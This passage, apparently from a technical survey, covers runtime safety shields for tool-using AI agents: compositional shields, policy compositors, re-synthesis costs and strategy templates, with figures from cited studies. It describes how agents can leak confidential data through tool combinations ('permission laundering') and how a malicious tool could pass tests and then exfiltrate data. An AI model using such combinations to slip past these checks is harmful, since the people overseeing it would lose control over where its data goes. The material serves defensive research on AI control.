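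| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, fixed limits | Score, adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
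| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash. This is expected from the theorem, because the test environments met its assumptions and the budgets were small, at one in a thousand for the first task and one in ten million per episode for the others. Adaptive limits recovered much or nearly all of the performance lost under fixed limits, and the robot couldn't learn to cross the river without them. The shields added at most 15% to training time.

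### What would have to carry over to tools

Feng and colleagues tested only physical control tasks, not software tools. Their aircraft task is the closest parallel. The shield treats the other aircraft as an adversary until enough evidence shows that it is following the standard rules for avoiding collisions, and then permits gentler manoeuvres. An operator could likewise give a new tool every warning label and remove each one as evidence shows it doesn't apply. Removing a possible outcome from a sound label leaves the remaining outcomes in W, so the operator can relax the shield without a new proof if the evidence is right.

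The method suits quantities such as a failure rate. Suppose `revoke_link` fails with an unknown probability p, independently on each call. At first the shield has no useful upper limit on p and blocks `share_link`. The operator then revokes 1,000 test links without a failure. If p were 0.7% or more, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time, so the operator can set the limit at 0.7% and deduct 0.1% from the safety budget. If the shield now requires four remaining calls for `share_link` instead of three, the agent has time to call `revoke_link` twice before `done`, and both calls would fail in at most about one in 20,000 runs. This guarantee is probabilistic, like those of the threshold shields that Könighofer and colleagues describe, and is weaker than the original one.

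Even this modest result needs assumptions that are easier to justify for trains. It assumes that the two calls fail independently, which they may not, since a server breakdown would make both fail. It also assumes that the tool stays the same after the tests. Feng and colleagues can handle a track whose slope varies because they assume a maximum rate at which the slope changes, and their shield loosens its limit at that rate as the train moves away from a measured point. A software tool's behaviour has no maximum rate of change, since a single update can change it completely.

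Tests are even weaker against deliberate deception. A malicious tool could behave correctly for 1,000 calls and then send data out when it receives a file with a particular name, so passing tests can't justify removing `sends_outside`. Removing it is justified if the tool runs in a sandbox without network access, because the tool then has no way to send anything out.

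## Can a shield be assembled from one part per tool?

Engineers can build a shield from one part per tool, but proving each part correct doesn't prove the whole shield correct. They still have to check how the parts interact, and if the rules include obligations, that check can take as much computation as building one large shield.

The hope is that every tool would arrive with its own small shield or contract, written by people who know the tool. When a server added a tool, the client would plug in one more part and change nothing else. The result would be a compositional shield, meaning one assembled from separately computed parts. The simplest way to combine the parts is to allow an action only if all of them allow it:

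**Allowed(s) = Allowed₁(s) ∩ Allowed₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Allowedₙ(s)**

Each part of a combined shield keeps the agent out of the positions that its own rule forbids, and adding parts can't undo that, since they only take actions away. But the combined shield fails if no part contains the rule that matters, or if the agent reaches a position where the parts have no allowed action in common.

### What a tool can bring with it

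The easiest part to supply with a tool is a model of its outcomes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes packaging tools in "capability modules". Each module comes with proofs that its model covers everything its tools do and that its records stay accurate. It also has an idle model, which lists what may change while none of its tools is running. For example, a merchant can charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so a payment module's idle model has to include such charges.

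These proofs stay valid in a combined system if each module's tools change other modules' facts only in ways those modules' idle models allow. In the office, the idle model for links would rule out links opening or closing by themselves. The new tool `upload_file` meets this condition if it only copies documents to a website. If it also opens a public link, the old proof about links no longer applies, even though the link tools haven't changed.

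Rules are harder to package than models. A rule such as "every payment needs a booking confirmation" involves two modules, so the designers of the whole system have to add it and complete the proofs it requires. In Ciliberto and colleagues' approach, which also avoids computing a shield in advance, the agent attaches to each call a machine-checkable proof that the call preserves the rules, and a program checks the proof before the call runs. The designers must still prove that a built-in control routine can maintain the rules starting from any position that satisfies them, which is much like proving that a set of positions is self-sustaining.

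### Harm that arises only in combination

Suppose `read_private` comes with a part that checks whether the user may open the file, and `send_external` comes with a part that checks the recipient's address. Even if both parts work correctly, the agent can still read a confidential file and email it to a customer. Rule 1 is about the two tools together, so neither tool's developer had a reason to write it.

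*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering". In its example, an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary out, passing every tool's permission check.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) explains the failure mathematically. Let cl(A) be everything an agent can achieve starting from a set of capabilities A. If each further capability depended on only one earlier capability, then:

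**cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)**

A leak needs both private data and an outside channel, so two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. A map of single arrows from one capability to another can't express this, because it implies that combining two safe sets is always safe. A security team that draws such a map of its tools will therefore miss the danger. The team could instead list the smallest unsafe sets of capabilities, but the paper proves that computing the full list is hard in general.

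Vulnerabilities that need a combination of tools seem to be common. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities (82.7%) needed more than one tool. (This is Chris Schneider of Microsoft, not the Schneider who analysed monitors in 2000.) The program used in the test was built to look for multi-tool problems, so their share among all vulnerabilities may be lower.

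ChainCaps attaches the missing rule to the data. Every value carries a list of the places where it may go, and when a tool combines several values, the result may go only to places on all of their lists. A summary of a confidential file therefore inherits the file's limits. The system runs as a proxy between client and servers, so neither the agent nor the servers need changes. Like labels, it depends on correct declarations for each tool. Jiang and colleagues claim safety only for data movements that the proxy can observe. If the model restates a confidential fact in its own words, the proxy may not detect it.

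### Parts that together block every way to finish

Adding the missing rules can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the company decides that people outside must hear from the agent before it closes any links:

- Rule 3: the agent may call `revoke_link` only after an earlier `send_external`.

The engineers compute two parts: a privacy part that enforces Rule 1 and a notice part that enforces Rule 3. Both also enforce Rule 2 and the limit of six calls. The table shows what the parts allow when the agent has read private data and opened a link but has not sent a message.

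| Calls left | Privacy part allows | Notice part allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | `read_private`, `share_link`, `revoke_link` | `read_private`, `share_link`, `send_external` | `read_private`, `share_link` |
| 3 | `read_private`, `share_link`, `revoke_link` | `send_external` | nothing |

Suppose an agent reads a file, shares a link and reads another file. Both parts allow these calls, and either part alone would still let the agent finish. Under the privacy part, it can call `revoke_link` and then `done`. Under the notice part, it can call `send_external`, `revoke_link` and `done`. With both parts, the agent cannot finish, even though it has three calls left, because Rule 1 blocks `send_external`, Rule 3 blocks `revoke_link` until the message is sent, and Rule 2 blocks `done` while the link is open.

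A shield computed from all three rules at once avoids this. It must track a third fact, whether a message has gone out, which gives 48 positions. Of these, 42 are in both parts' winning regions, but the joint winning region has only 38, leaving out the four in the table. Until the agent has sent a message, the joint shield keeps it out of those four by blocking `share_link` after a private read and `read_private` while a link is open. Neither part would block these actions early in a run.

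Control engineers have known about this problem for decades. In modular supervisory control, which *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) traces to work from 1988, an algorithm computes a separate supervisor for each requirement. Each supervisor alone leaves the system able to finish its tasks, but together they can prevent it from finishing. The remedy is to check the supervisors for conflicts and compute a coordinator if there are any. In the office, the coordinator would add the joint shield's extra blocks on `share_link` and `read_private`.

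That check takes the most computation. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) noted that no algorithm was known whose running time for this check grows only polynomially. For the office, a program can search all 48 positions, but the number of positions grows as fast as it does for a single large shield.

A check that takes less computation can miss the problem. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which keeps a library of contracts and checks each one separately at every call. Before deployment, it tests whether some run could satisfy all the contracts together. The three office rules would pass this test, because a run that immediately calls `done` satisfies them all. The test doesn't check whether the agent can still finish from every position it might reach.

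Separate parts work much better if stopping is always possible and safe. Every part then allows `stop` in every position, so the parts always have at least one action in common. This may help explain ContrAgent's good results on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. If the procedure forbids a task, an agent complies by not doing it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while the share of permitted tasks completed fell only from 91% to 90%. When a second language model judged each call instead, the share of forbidden tasks blocked was also 98%, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted tasks.

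### Promises in a fixed order

If stopping isn't always safe, engineers can compute each part assuming that the other parts meet certain guarantees. An assume-guarantee contract states a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the agent guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations.

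The danger is circular reasoning. Suppose part A keeps its promise if part B does, and part B keeps its promise if part A does. Both statements can be true while both parts fail. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, prevent this by putting the agents in order. Each agent may rely only on promises made by agents before it, and the first relies on nobody. Their method has five steps:

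1. Choose a promise for each agent, so that all the promises together imply the overall safety rule.
2. For each agent, remove from the model all behaviour that would break an earlier agent's promise.
3. Keep only the facts that this agent can observe.
4. Compute an ordinary shield for its promise in the resulting small model.
5. Run all the shields side by side, without any communication between them.

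The main example is a line of cars, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the front car, and each of the others chooses an acceleration once a second. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Requiring each car only to keep a safe distance from the car ahead doesn't work, because no shield can guarantee this for a car in the middle. The car behind might hit it, leaving both cars damaged and stationary, and the one in front could then no longer control its distance to the next car.

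Working from the back of the line to the front solves the problem. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so it can guarantee that it won't hit the car ahead without assuming anything. The second car assumes that guarantee and guarantees in turn that it won't hit the third, and so on up the line.

Computing separate shields was much faster than computing one for the whole group. For three cars with a maximum gap of 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the single shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. In a second example, a chemical plant with ten connected production units, computing all the shields took less than a second.

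In the office deadlock, the choice of promises affects how much the shield restricts the agent. The privacy part could promise that the agent reads private data only after it has sent a message. The notice part can rely on this, because `send_external` is then still allowed whenever a link is open and no message has gone out. But an agent that only needs to read one private file would first have to email someone outside the company. A better option is for the notice part to promise that the agent opens links only after its first message. The agent can then revoke every link it opens, and the only unnecessary restriction is that it can't share a link before sending the message.

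Cars also differ from tools in what their shields restrict. Each car's shield restricts only that car's acceleration, so two shields can't conflict over the same choice, but the parts of an office shield all restrict the agent's next call. The theorem that Brorholt and colleagues prove applies only if the combined shield exists, which requires the parts to have an allowed action in common in every position. The deadlock example violates this requirement.

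The order helps show which parts a tool change affects. If a new part comes last, no other part relies on it, and the earlier proofs remain valid as long as the new tool changes the facts they depend on only in ways they already allow for. If a server removes or alters a tool that supports an early promise, the engineers have to recheck every part that relies on that promise.

### When the agent can't be sure of its position

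Splitting a model into parts is even more useful when the shield can't determine which position the agent is in. Suppose a call to `revoke_link` times out. The link may be open or closed, so the shield must allow only actions that are safe in both cases. In general, the shield has to track a set of possible positions. The 24 office positions form about 16.8 million such sets, although most would never occur.

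*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into regions and computes a shield for each. For a maze, the regions can be the four quarters of the grid. Each regional model also includes the squares just across its border and treats the run as finished when the agent reaches one of them. If the agent might be in either of two regions, it may take only actions that both regions' shields allow.

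In four kinds of grid task, the researchers compared this with computing one shield for the whole model. The table gives some of their computing times.

| Task | Grid size | One shield | Regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 6 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze with traps | 10 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Escaping a faster robot | 8 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot | 10 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercepting a robot | 16 | more than 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

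The largest task Carr and colleagues solved with one shield had 10,368 states. The largest they solved in parts, among those whose states they could count, had 49,235, almost five times as many. They describe the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of problem they can handle, but their state counts support a smaller figure.

In training, neither the regional shields nor the single shield allowed a safety violation, while unshielded agents averaged 3,153. Agents reached their goal less often with the regional shields during training, in 75% of runs compared with 90% for the single shield, although both reached 95% afterwards. The theorem for combining regional shields similarly guarantees safety but not progress. It proves that no permitted run enters a forbidden state, but not that there is always an action all the shields permit.

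Both methods require someone to supply information first. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and describe finding them as "an art". Carr and colleagues chose the regions by hand and assume that the possible transitions are known. For an office agent, engineers would need to know a new tool's possible outcomes, and which facts it shares with other tools, before they could build its part of the shield. Neither team tested what happens when a component is added or changes after the shields are in place.

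### One combined policy for a whole session

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft published in July 2026, is designed for tools that an agent combines at runtime. Every tool carries a policy in a standard format. When a session starts, the compositor merges the policies of all the tools in it into the most restrictive combination:

- The session takes the highest sensitivity level of any tool, on a scale of Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted.
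- If one tool's policy bans sending data outside, the ban covers the whole session.
- Each security control takes its strictest setting.
- The session may run only in network zones that every tool permits.
- The shortest time limit applies.

The compositor rejects the session if the result contradicts itself, for example if it combines Confidential data with a tool that sends data outside. It checks all the tools together because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. If one tool permits zones A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, every pair shares a zone but no zone is permitted by all three.

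Adding a tool to a chain can make the combined policy stricter but never looser. Schneider and colleagues value this because a reviewer who has approved a chain needs to consider only what the next tool adds. The earlier result for shields was the opposite, in that adding a tool never shrinks the winning region, because the agent may ignore the new tool. The compositor is designed on the assumption that data from any tool in the session may reach any other, so even a tool that the agent never calls can reduce the agent's permissions.

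During the session, the compositor also keeps a taint state, which records the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has accessed and whether any of that data must stay inside. Both entries can only become stricter. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents, queries salary data, and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The compositor blocks the upload and ends the session. The taint state works much like the fact "private data read" in the office shield.

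Schneider and colleagues ran the merging step on a catalogue of 32 tools that share 16 policies. In the default clearance mode, every tool must have clearance for the session's highest sensitivity level. The alternative taint mode drops this requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from outbound tools.

| Combinations tested | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
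| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Pairs of tools, in both orders | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These rates follow almost entirely from how the catalogue assigns sensitivity levels. Clearance mode permits policies to combine only within one level, and it never permits the email policy to combine with another. Six policies are Confidential, four besides email are Internal, three are Public and two are Restricted, which gives 15 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 25 permitted pairs. In taint mode, the 12 policies that keep data inside can combine with one another, as can the three Public ones, which gives 66 + 3 = 69 permitted pairs. By the same reasoning, the compositor would block 99.1% of sets of four policies in clearance mode and 72.8% in taint mode.

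The percentages count every combination equally, including many that no task would need, so they don't show how much useful work the compositor prevents. Individual combinations are more informative. In clearance mode, a coding agent can't read a file and run a shell command in the same session, because the file reader is Confidential and the shell is Restricted. It also can't read a file and ask the user a question, because the catalogue labels the question tool Internal. Taint mode permits both combinations. Neither mode lets an agent read files and search the web in one session, which coding agents routinely do.

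The office agent would have the same difficulty. If `read_private` is Confidential and `send_external` sends data outside, the compositor's merging step rejects any session that includes both, before the session starts. Taint tracking alone would come close to what the synthesised shield does, but it never runs in such a session. Under the catalogue's own policies, the compositor would also reject the salary-data scenario, so that scenario shows only what the runtime check could do by itself.

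Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long workflows into smaller sessions. This works if someone correctly labels the data that passes between them, because a session whose input has no known sensitivity starts at Public. They also argue that it is better to be too strict than too lenient, since an operator can correct an unnecessary block but can't undo a leak. This argument is convincing for confidentiality but, as with default-deny, less convincing for obligations. The compositor permits no further calls once it ends a session, so an open link would stay open.

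### Repairing a dangerous call

A more targeted approach is to look for the specific combinations that cause harm and change only the calls that would complete them. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper on the website of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes an "interaction-barrier shield" called CAPSPLIT-IB. It represents each unsafe combination as a weighted link among several capabilities, which avoids the limits of a map with single arrows. When a proposed call would complete an unsafe combination, the shield looks for the least disruptive change that makes the call acceptable. In the office, removing an attachment might be less disruptive than blocking the whole message.

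The paper also introduces CCL-Bench, which turns existing security tests into matched variants to measure how capabilities interact. For example, it is meant to show whether an untrusted message, private data and an outbound tool are riskier together than their separate risks would suggest.

Across tasks from three benchmarks, the shield reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18% and kept the agents more useful than defences that track data flows did. This is good evidence that targeting combinations can stop most attacks without the compositor's broad restrictions. The shield doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that shield synthesis does, because some attacks still succeeded and a new tool may create a combination that the shield doesn't yet represent.

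## How much must be computed again when the tool list changes?

Re-synthesis means computing a shield again after the rules, the model or the tools have changed. For an agent with a small model, this can take less than a second, and most of the work is describing the new tool correctly. The computation grows quickly when new tools add new facts to the model, because each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states.

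The work has four parts:

- **Formalising the tool.** Engineers list every outcome a call may have, work out which facts it changes, and decide whether the rules need a new fact.
- **Rebuilding the game.** Software adds the tool's transitions to the model.
- **Solving the game.** An algorithm computes the winning region W and the allowed actions.
- **Checking the result.** A separate program confirms that the solver made no mistake, and engineers confirm that the new shield still lets the agent do its ordinary work.

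When a tool is removed, the software only has to delete its transitions, so no formalising is needed. Adding or altering a tool requires all four steps. MENTOR would also require formalising for each new set of tools.

The automatic part of the check takes one pass through W, in which a program confirms that every position has an allowed action and that every outcome of an allowed action stays in W. This catches bugs in the solver but not errors in the model, because the program uses the same model as the solver. To find errors in the model, engineers have to compare it with the tool's code or with the results of test calls.

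### Existing facts or a new fact

The office example is too small to show how the amount of computation grows. A larger agent might have 10 yes-or-no facts, 30 tools and two possible outcomes per call, such as success and failure. Ten facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so the game would have 1,024 × 30 × 2 = 61,440 transitions.

| Situation | States | Tools | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,024 | 30 | 61,440 |
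| One tool removed | 1,024 | 29 | 59,392 |
| One tool added, using existing facts | 1,024 | 31 | 63,488 |
| One tool added, with one new fact | 2,048 | 31 | 126,976 |

A tool like `post_webhook`, which only sends data outside, needs no new fact. It adds 2,048 transitions, or about 3%. A tool like `grant_access` needs a fact for whether access is outstanding, and the game more than doubles. (A limit on the number of calls multiplies every figure in the table by that limit but leaves the proportions the same.)

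A new fact also makes more work for the engineers, who have to check whether each of the 30 old tools can grant or withdraw access. Software can fill in "no change" by default, but if one of those defaults is wrong, the model is missing a real outcome and the proof doesn't cover that tool.

Suppose, for illustration, that a solver processes a million transitions a second. It needs 0.06 seconds to solve the original game and 0.13 seconds after the new fact is added. If ten new tools each add a fact, the agent has 20 facts and 40 tools, and the game has about 84 million transitions, which take 84 seconds. Ten more such tools bring the total to 107 billion transitions, which take about 30 hours. Many solvers may be much faster because they use formulas that each represent many states, but engineers still have good reason to reuse existing facts where they can.

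The solver can reuse the old W. Removing a tool can only shrink W, so the solver can start from the old W instead of all non-bad positions. If a tool is added, W can only grow, so the solver can keep every position in the old W and examine only the others. For example, when the office server adds `revoke_and_done`, the solver has to examine only two positions. The software then has to update the list of allowed actions, since some old actions may have become safe.

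Operators can also compute shields for tool removals in advance. For the larger agent, covering the loss of any one of its 30 tools means processing about 1.8 million transitions in total. Covering the 435 ways to lose two tools adds about 25 million. At a million transitions a second, computing all 465 shields would take less than half a minute. The operator would then have a shield ready when a server breaks down, although replacing a shield in the middle of a run raises other problems.

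### How the kind of rule affects the cost

The solving time also depends on the rules. The table gives worst-case times, the first three as a function of the size of the game and the last as a function of the length of the formula.

| Kind of rule | Example | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The agent never sends anything outside after a private read | Proportional to the number of transitions |
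| Recurring goal | Links are closed again and again | Proportional to states × transitions |
| GR(1) | If the link service keeps coming back, links are closed again and again | Polynomial in the size of the game |
| Any formula in linear temporal logic | Any combination of the above | Doubly exponential in the length of the formula |

A new fact roughly doubles the solving time for a safety rule. For a recurring goal, it roughly quadruples the worst-case solving time, because the number of states and the number of transitions both double.

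GR(1) stands for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". It is a restricted form of linear temporal logic in which every specification is an "if … then" statement with assumptions about the environment on one side and guarantees by the system on the other. As Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, each side may contain:

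- conditions on the starting state,
- rules about single steps, which must always hold, and
- events that must happen infinitely often.

The example in the table becomes G F `link_service_up` → G F ¬`link_open`, where G F means "infinitely often". If the link service stays down forever, the assumption is false, so the formula holds whatever the agent does.

Without such restrictions, the worst-case number of steps grows extremely fast with the length of the formula. If it were 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, it would rise from 65,536 at length 4 to about 4.3 billion at length 5. Practical formulas often take far fewer steps than the worst case, but an operator can't rely on that when a new tool requires a new rule.

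The office rules avoid this problem because the limit of six calls turns finishing into a safety property. An agent that runs for months, such as one that monitors a mailbox, may have no natural limit. Its developers would need recurring goals or GR(1), and re-synthesis would take longer.

### How strategy templates work

Strategy templates are a way to reuse earlier results for such rules. A strategy template is a compact description of many winning strategies, made by marking certain actions in each position. In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Anand and colleagues compute it as follows:

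1. Solve the game to find W.
2. Mark every action that can lead out of W as unsafe. The agent must never take it.
3. For a goal that must recur, work backwards from the goal. At each stage, collect the agent's actions that bring it one stage closer into a "live group". If a run keeps returning to the positions where these actions start, the agent must keep taking actions from the group.
4. For a condition that must eventually hold for good, mark the actions that break or delay it as "co-live". The agent may take these only a finite number of times.

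Suppose the office agent runs indefinitely, without `done` or a call limit, and must close its links again and again. Calling `send_external` after a private read is unsafe. Calls to `revoke_link` while a link is open form a live group, so the agent may revoke a link immediately or after fifty other calls, but it can't put this off forever. If another rule required links to stay closed from some point on, every action that leaves a link open would be co-live.

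Software extracts a single strategy from a template by removing the unsafe and co-live actions and alternating between the rest. This takes time proportional to the number of transitions. Computing the template has the same worst-case time as solving the game in the ordinary way.

If all the rules are safety rules, the template contains only unsafe actions, so it is the same as the shield described earlier. Templates add a benefit only when rules require something to keep happening or eventually stop.

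### Adding a rule or losing an action

When a new rule arrives, Anand and colleagues' tool, PeSTel, computes a template for that rule alone and merges its marks with the old ones. It then checks for positions where every action is unsafe or co-live, and for live groups that have no usable action in at least one of their starting positions. If it finds no such conflict, the merged template satisfies all the rules and the old part does not need to be recomputed.

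For example, a company might require links to stay closed from some point on, and later add a rule that a link must be open again and again. The new rule puts `share_link` in a live group, but the old one makes it co-live. This conflict is genuine, because no agent can satisfy both rules. After any conflict, PeSTel requires the agent to eventually stop visiting the affected positions, and computes the templates again. Some conflicts are reported even though the rules are compatible, and the method can then miss solutions, but it found the complete winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games.

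Anand and colleagues compared PeSTel with GenZiel, a solver that starts over whenever a rule is added. They took games from a yearly competition for synthesis programs and added random rules.

| How the rules arrived | PeSTel, average time | GenZiel, average time | Games in which PeSTel was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| One at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

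With rules given at the start, PeSTel was faster in most of the comparisons, but its average time was higher because a few hard games took it much longer. Most of these games have no winning positions, which GenZiel detects quickly. With rules added one at a time, PeSTel also exceeded the ten-second limit in two games and GenZiel in none. Overall, the results show that reusing templates saves time when rules keep arriving.

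Templates also help when actions disappear. The software marks the missing actions as unsafe, checks for conflicts, and solves the game again only if it finds one. The researchers made randomly chosen actions unavailable in more than 200 games. Most games had no conflict even when 30% of the actions were missing, and the conflicts that did occur affected very few positions.

This result is less reassuring for tool removal than for random faults, because removing a tool deletes the same action everywhere, while random faults usually leave the agent another way to do the same job. In the 30-tool example, one tool accounts for only 3.3% of the transitions, but it may be the only tool that closes links.

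The number of conflicting positions can also be smaller than the number of positions the agent loses. In the original office game, marking `revoke_link` as unsafe causes a conflict in only two positions, but losing the tool removes ten from W. The conflict check still correctly shows that recomputation is necessary.

If a missing action always becomes available again, and every position has another action that is neither unsafe nor co-live, the agent can use those other actions in the meantime and still meet its recurring goals. This works for a server that sometimes breaks down, provided the agent has no deadline. In the office, the agent might reach its call limit before the missing action returns.

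### Agents that share the same environment

A new rule for one agent can affect another. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) extends templates to two components that have different goals but share a workspace. In its example, a pen factory, two robots need to collect material from the same cell. If the second robot stayed there forever, the first could never do its job.

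Each robot computes one template for itself and another for what it needs from its neighbour. For instance, the first robot needs the second to keep leaving the shared cell. A program compares the templates, and if they conflict, both robots compute again with stricter requirements. This always ends after a finite number of rounds and finds a solution whenever one exists. When a rule is added for one robot, the two need to repeat these rounds only if the rule causes a new conflict.

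Anand and colleagues tested their tool, CoSMo, on 2,244 games in which rules arrived one at a time. With few rules, negotiation made CoSMo slower than GenZiel, but the gap narrowed as rules were added. Adding rules also made it more likely that no winning position remained, which again favoured GenZiel. In a second experiment, which kept five or six permanent rules and added one temporary rule at a time, CoSMo was clearly faster. An operator who often imposes short-term restrictions, such as a ban on outside messages during an audit, would be closest to this second case.

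In these games the players take turns, but in an office a second agent may open a link at the same moment as the first revokes one. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which both sides move at once. Its example is a robot that must reach a green cell alone while another robot moves around the same grid. Any fixed plan could fail if the other robot happened to make the matching moves, so the first robot has to choose its moves at random. It then succeeds with probability one, but there is no fixed limit on how many steps it may take.

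Anand and colleagues ran only small tests. They converted 171 turn-based games, selected four of them, and added random goals. Adding one recurring goal to an existing one caused a conflict in at most 36% of cases. Conflicts were more common with several new goals, or with goals that must eventually hold for good. Their program was noticeably slower than PeSTel, which they attribute to the programming language and the greater difficulty of these games.

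### Using a template as a shield

A template says that the agent must revoke links again and again, but it doesn't say when. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, turn templates into shields that increase the pressure on the agent gradually. (STARs is short for "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields".) The agent proposes a probability for each action, and the shield changes these probabilities:

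1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
2. It lowers the probability of a co-live action each time the agent takes it.
3. It raises the probability of the actions in a live group each time the agent could have taken one and didn't.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to one, sets very small probabilities to zero, and rescales again.

A setting called γ controls how much the shield changes the agent's probabilities. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the agent would normally choose `revoke_link` only 5% of the time when a link is open. After five choices without a revocation, the shield raises the probability to (0.05 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 37%. After 20, it is about 68%. Eventually the other probabilities become so small that the shield sets them to zero, and the agent has to revoke the link. An operator can raise γ during a run if revoking links becomes urgent.

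In an earlier version of the work, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) let a user change the task while a simulated robot was moving. The user could add walls to avoid or cells to visit, and the software recomputed the shield each time. These additions changed the rules but not the robot's possible moves.

The 2026 version also tests a deliberately crude model of a simulated lunar lander that had to touch down on a randomly placed helipad. The lander's real motion was too complex for a provably correct shield, so the researchers modeled each command as moving it one square on a grid. With a suitable γ, the lander landed safely on the pad in 87% of 200 simulations. This approach is useful for guiding a lander that could already land safely, but the 13% failure rate shows how much weaker the result is when the model doesn't match the system.

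STARs are also difficult to use with language-model agents, which usually submit a single call rather than the probability for every available action that STARs need. A simpler version could count how often the agent has put off a revocation and, after a set number of calls, allow only the revocation.

### Why a new tool is a harder case

The experiments with templates added rules to a fixed game or took actions away from it. A new tool changes the game itself by giving the agent new transitions.

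Templates mark the actions an agent must avoid. A new tool has no marks, so the most immediate danger is that a program treating unmarked actions as allowed would permit its use. The operator therefore has to mark the tool as unsafe in every position until engineers have modelled it, which amounts to default-deny.

Once the new tool has been modelled, the software can update a shield for safety rules quickly by keeping the old set of winning positions, W, and allowing the tool wherever all its outcomes stay in W. In the larger example, this requires checking 2,048 transitions instead of solving a game with 63,488. The resulting shield is sound, but it may block too much. In the office example, the quick update would allow `revoke_and_done` in all 22 old winning positions, but it would also keep seven blocks that the new tool has made unnecessary. The operator can use the quick update immediately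 and solve the full game later.

The quick update doesn't help with a tool that needs a new fact. Every position in the old W corresponds to one with no outstanding access. A successful call to `grant_access` always leads outside that set, so the shield would never allow it. Finding where the tool is safe requires solving the game with 126,976 transitions.

It can also fail for recurring goals. Suppose every old action in some position leads towards closing a link. The template then needs no live group there, because the agent makes progress whatever it does. If a new tool lets the agent stay in that position, the agent could call the tool forever and never close the link, without ever leaving W. The live groups therefore have to be computed again, even when the new tool breaks no safety rule.

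### Learning the model from observed runs

Formalising a tool takes human effort. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that instead learns the model by watching the agent. The program records what the agent does and what happens, builds a model that fits the records, and regularly computes a new shield from that model. It treats situations as the same if they have led to similar results, so the shield can sometimes block a harmful action that the agent hasn't yet tried.

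The researchers tested this on seven simulated tasks, training 30 agents per task with each method. In a car-racing task, the shield cut the number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour by about 77%. In a task where two robots share a small grid, it cut that number only from 6,996 to 5,623 per training run. The shield also made some trained agents worse, probably because it blocked useful exploration.

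The largest overhead was in a self-driving car task, where the total time rose from 14 minutes to 168. The additional 154 minutes come to less than 50 milliseconds for each of the 200,000 training steps. In a taxi task, the shield added less than five minutes. These times include learning the model, so they aren't comparable with the times for solving a game whose model is already known.

The method doesn't suit the office rules. Waga and colleagues treat an action as safe if the agent has never tried it in that situation, because otherwise the agent couldn't explore. For a new tool, this is the opposite of default-deny. The shield could learn that `post_webhook` leaks private files only after the tool had leaked one. The guarantee applies only once the records are complete enough for the learned model to cover the real system. An operator could still use the method with fake files and test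 accounts, then give engineers the learned model as a first draft.

### Repairing the rules

RepairRL, the system that Georgescu and colleagues built in 2025, starts from explicit assumptions about the environment and changes them when they prove false. It works in four steps:

1. A monitor notices that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
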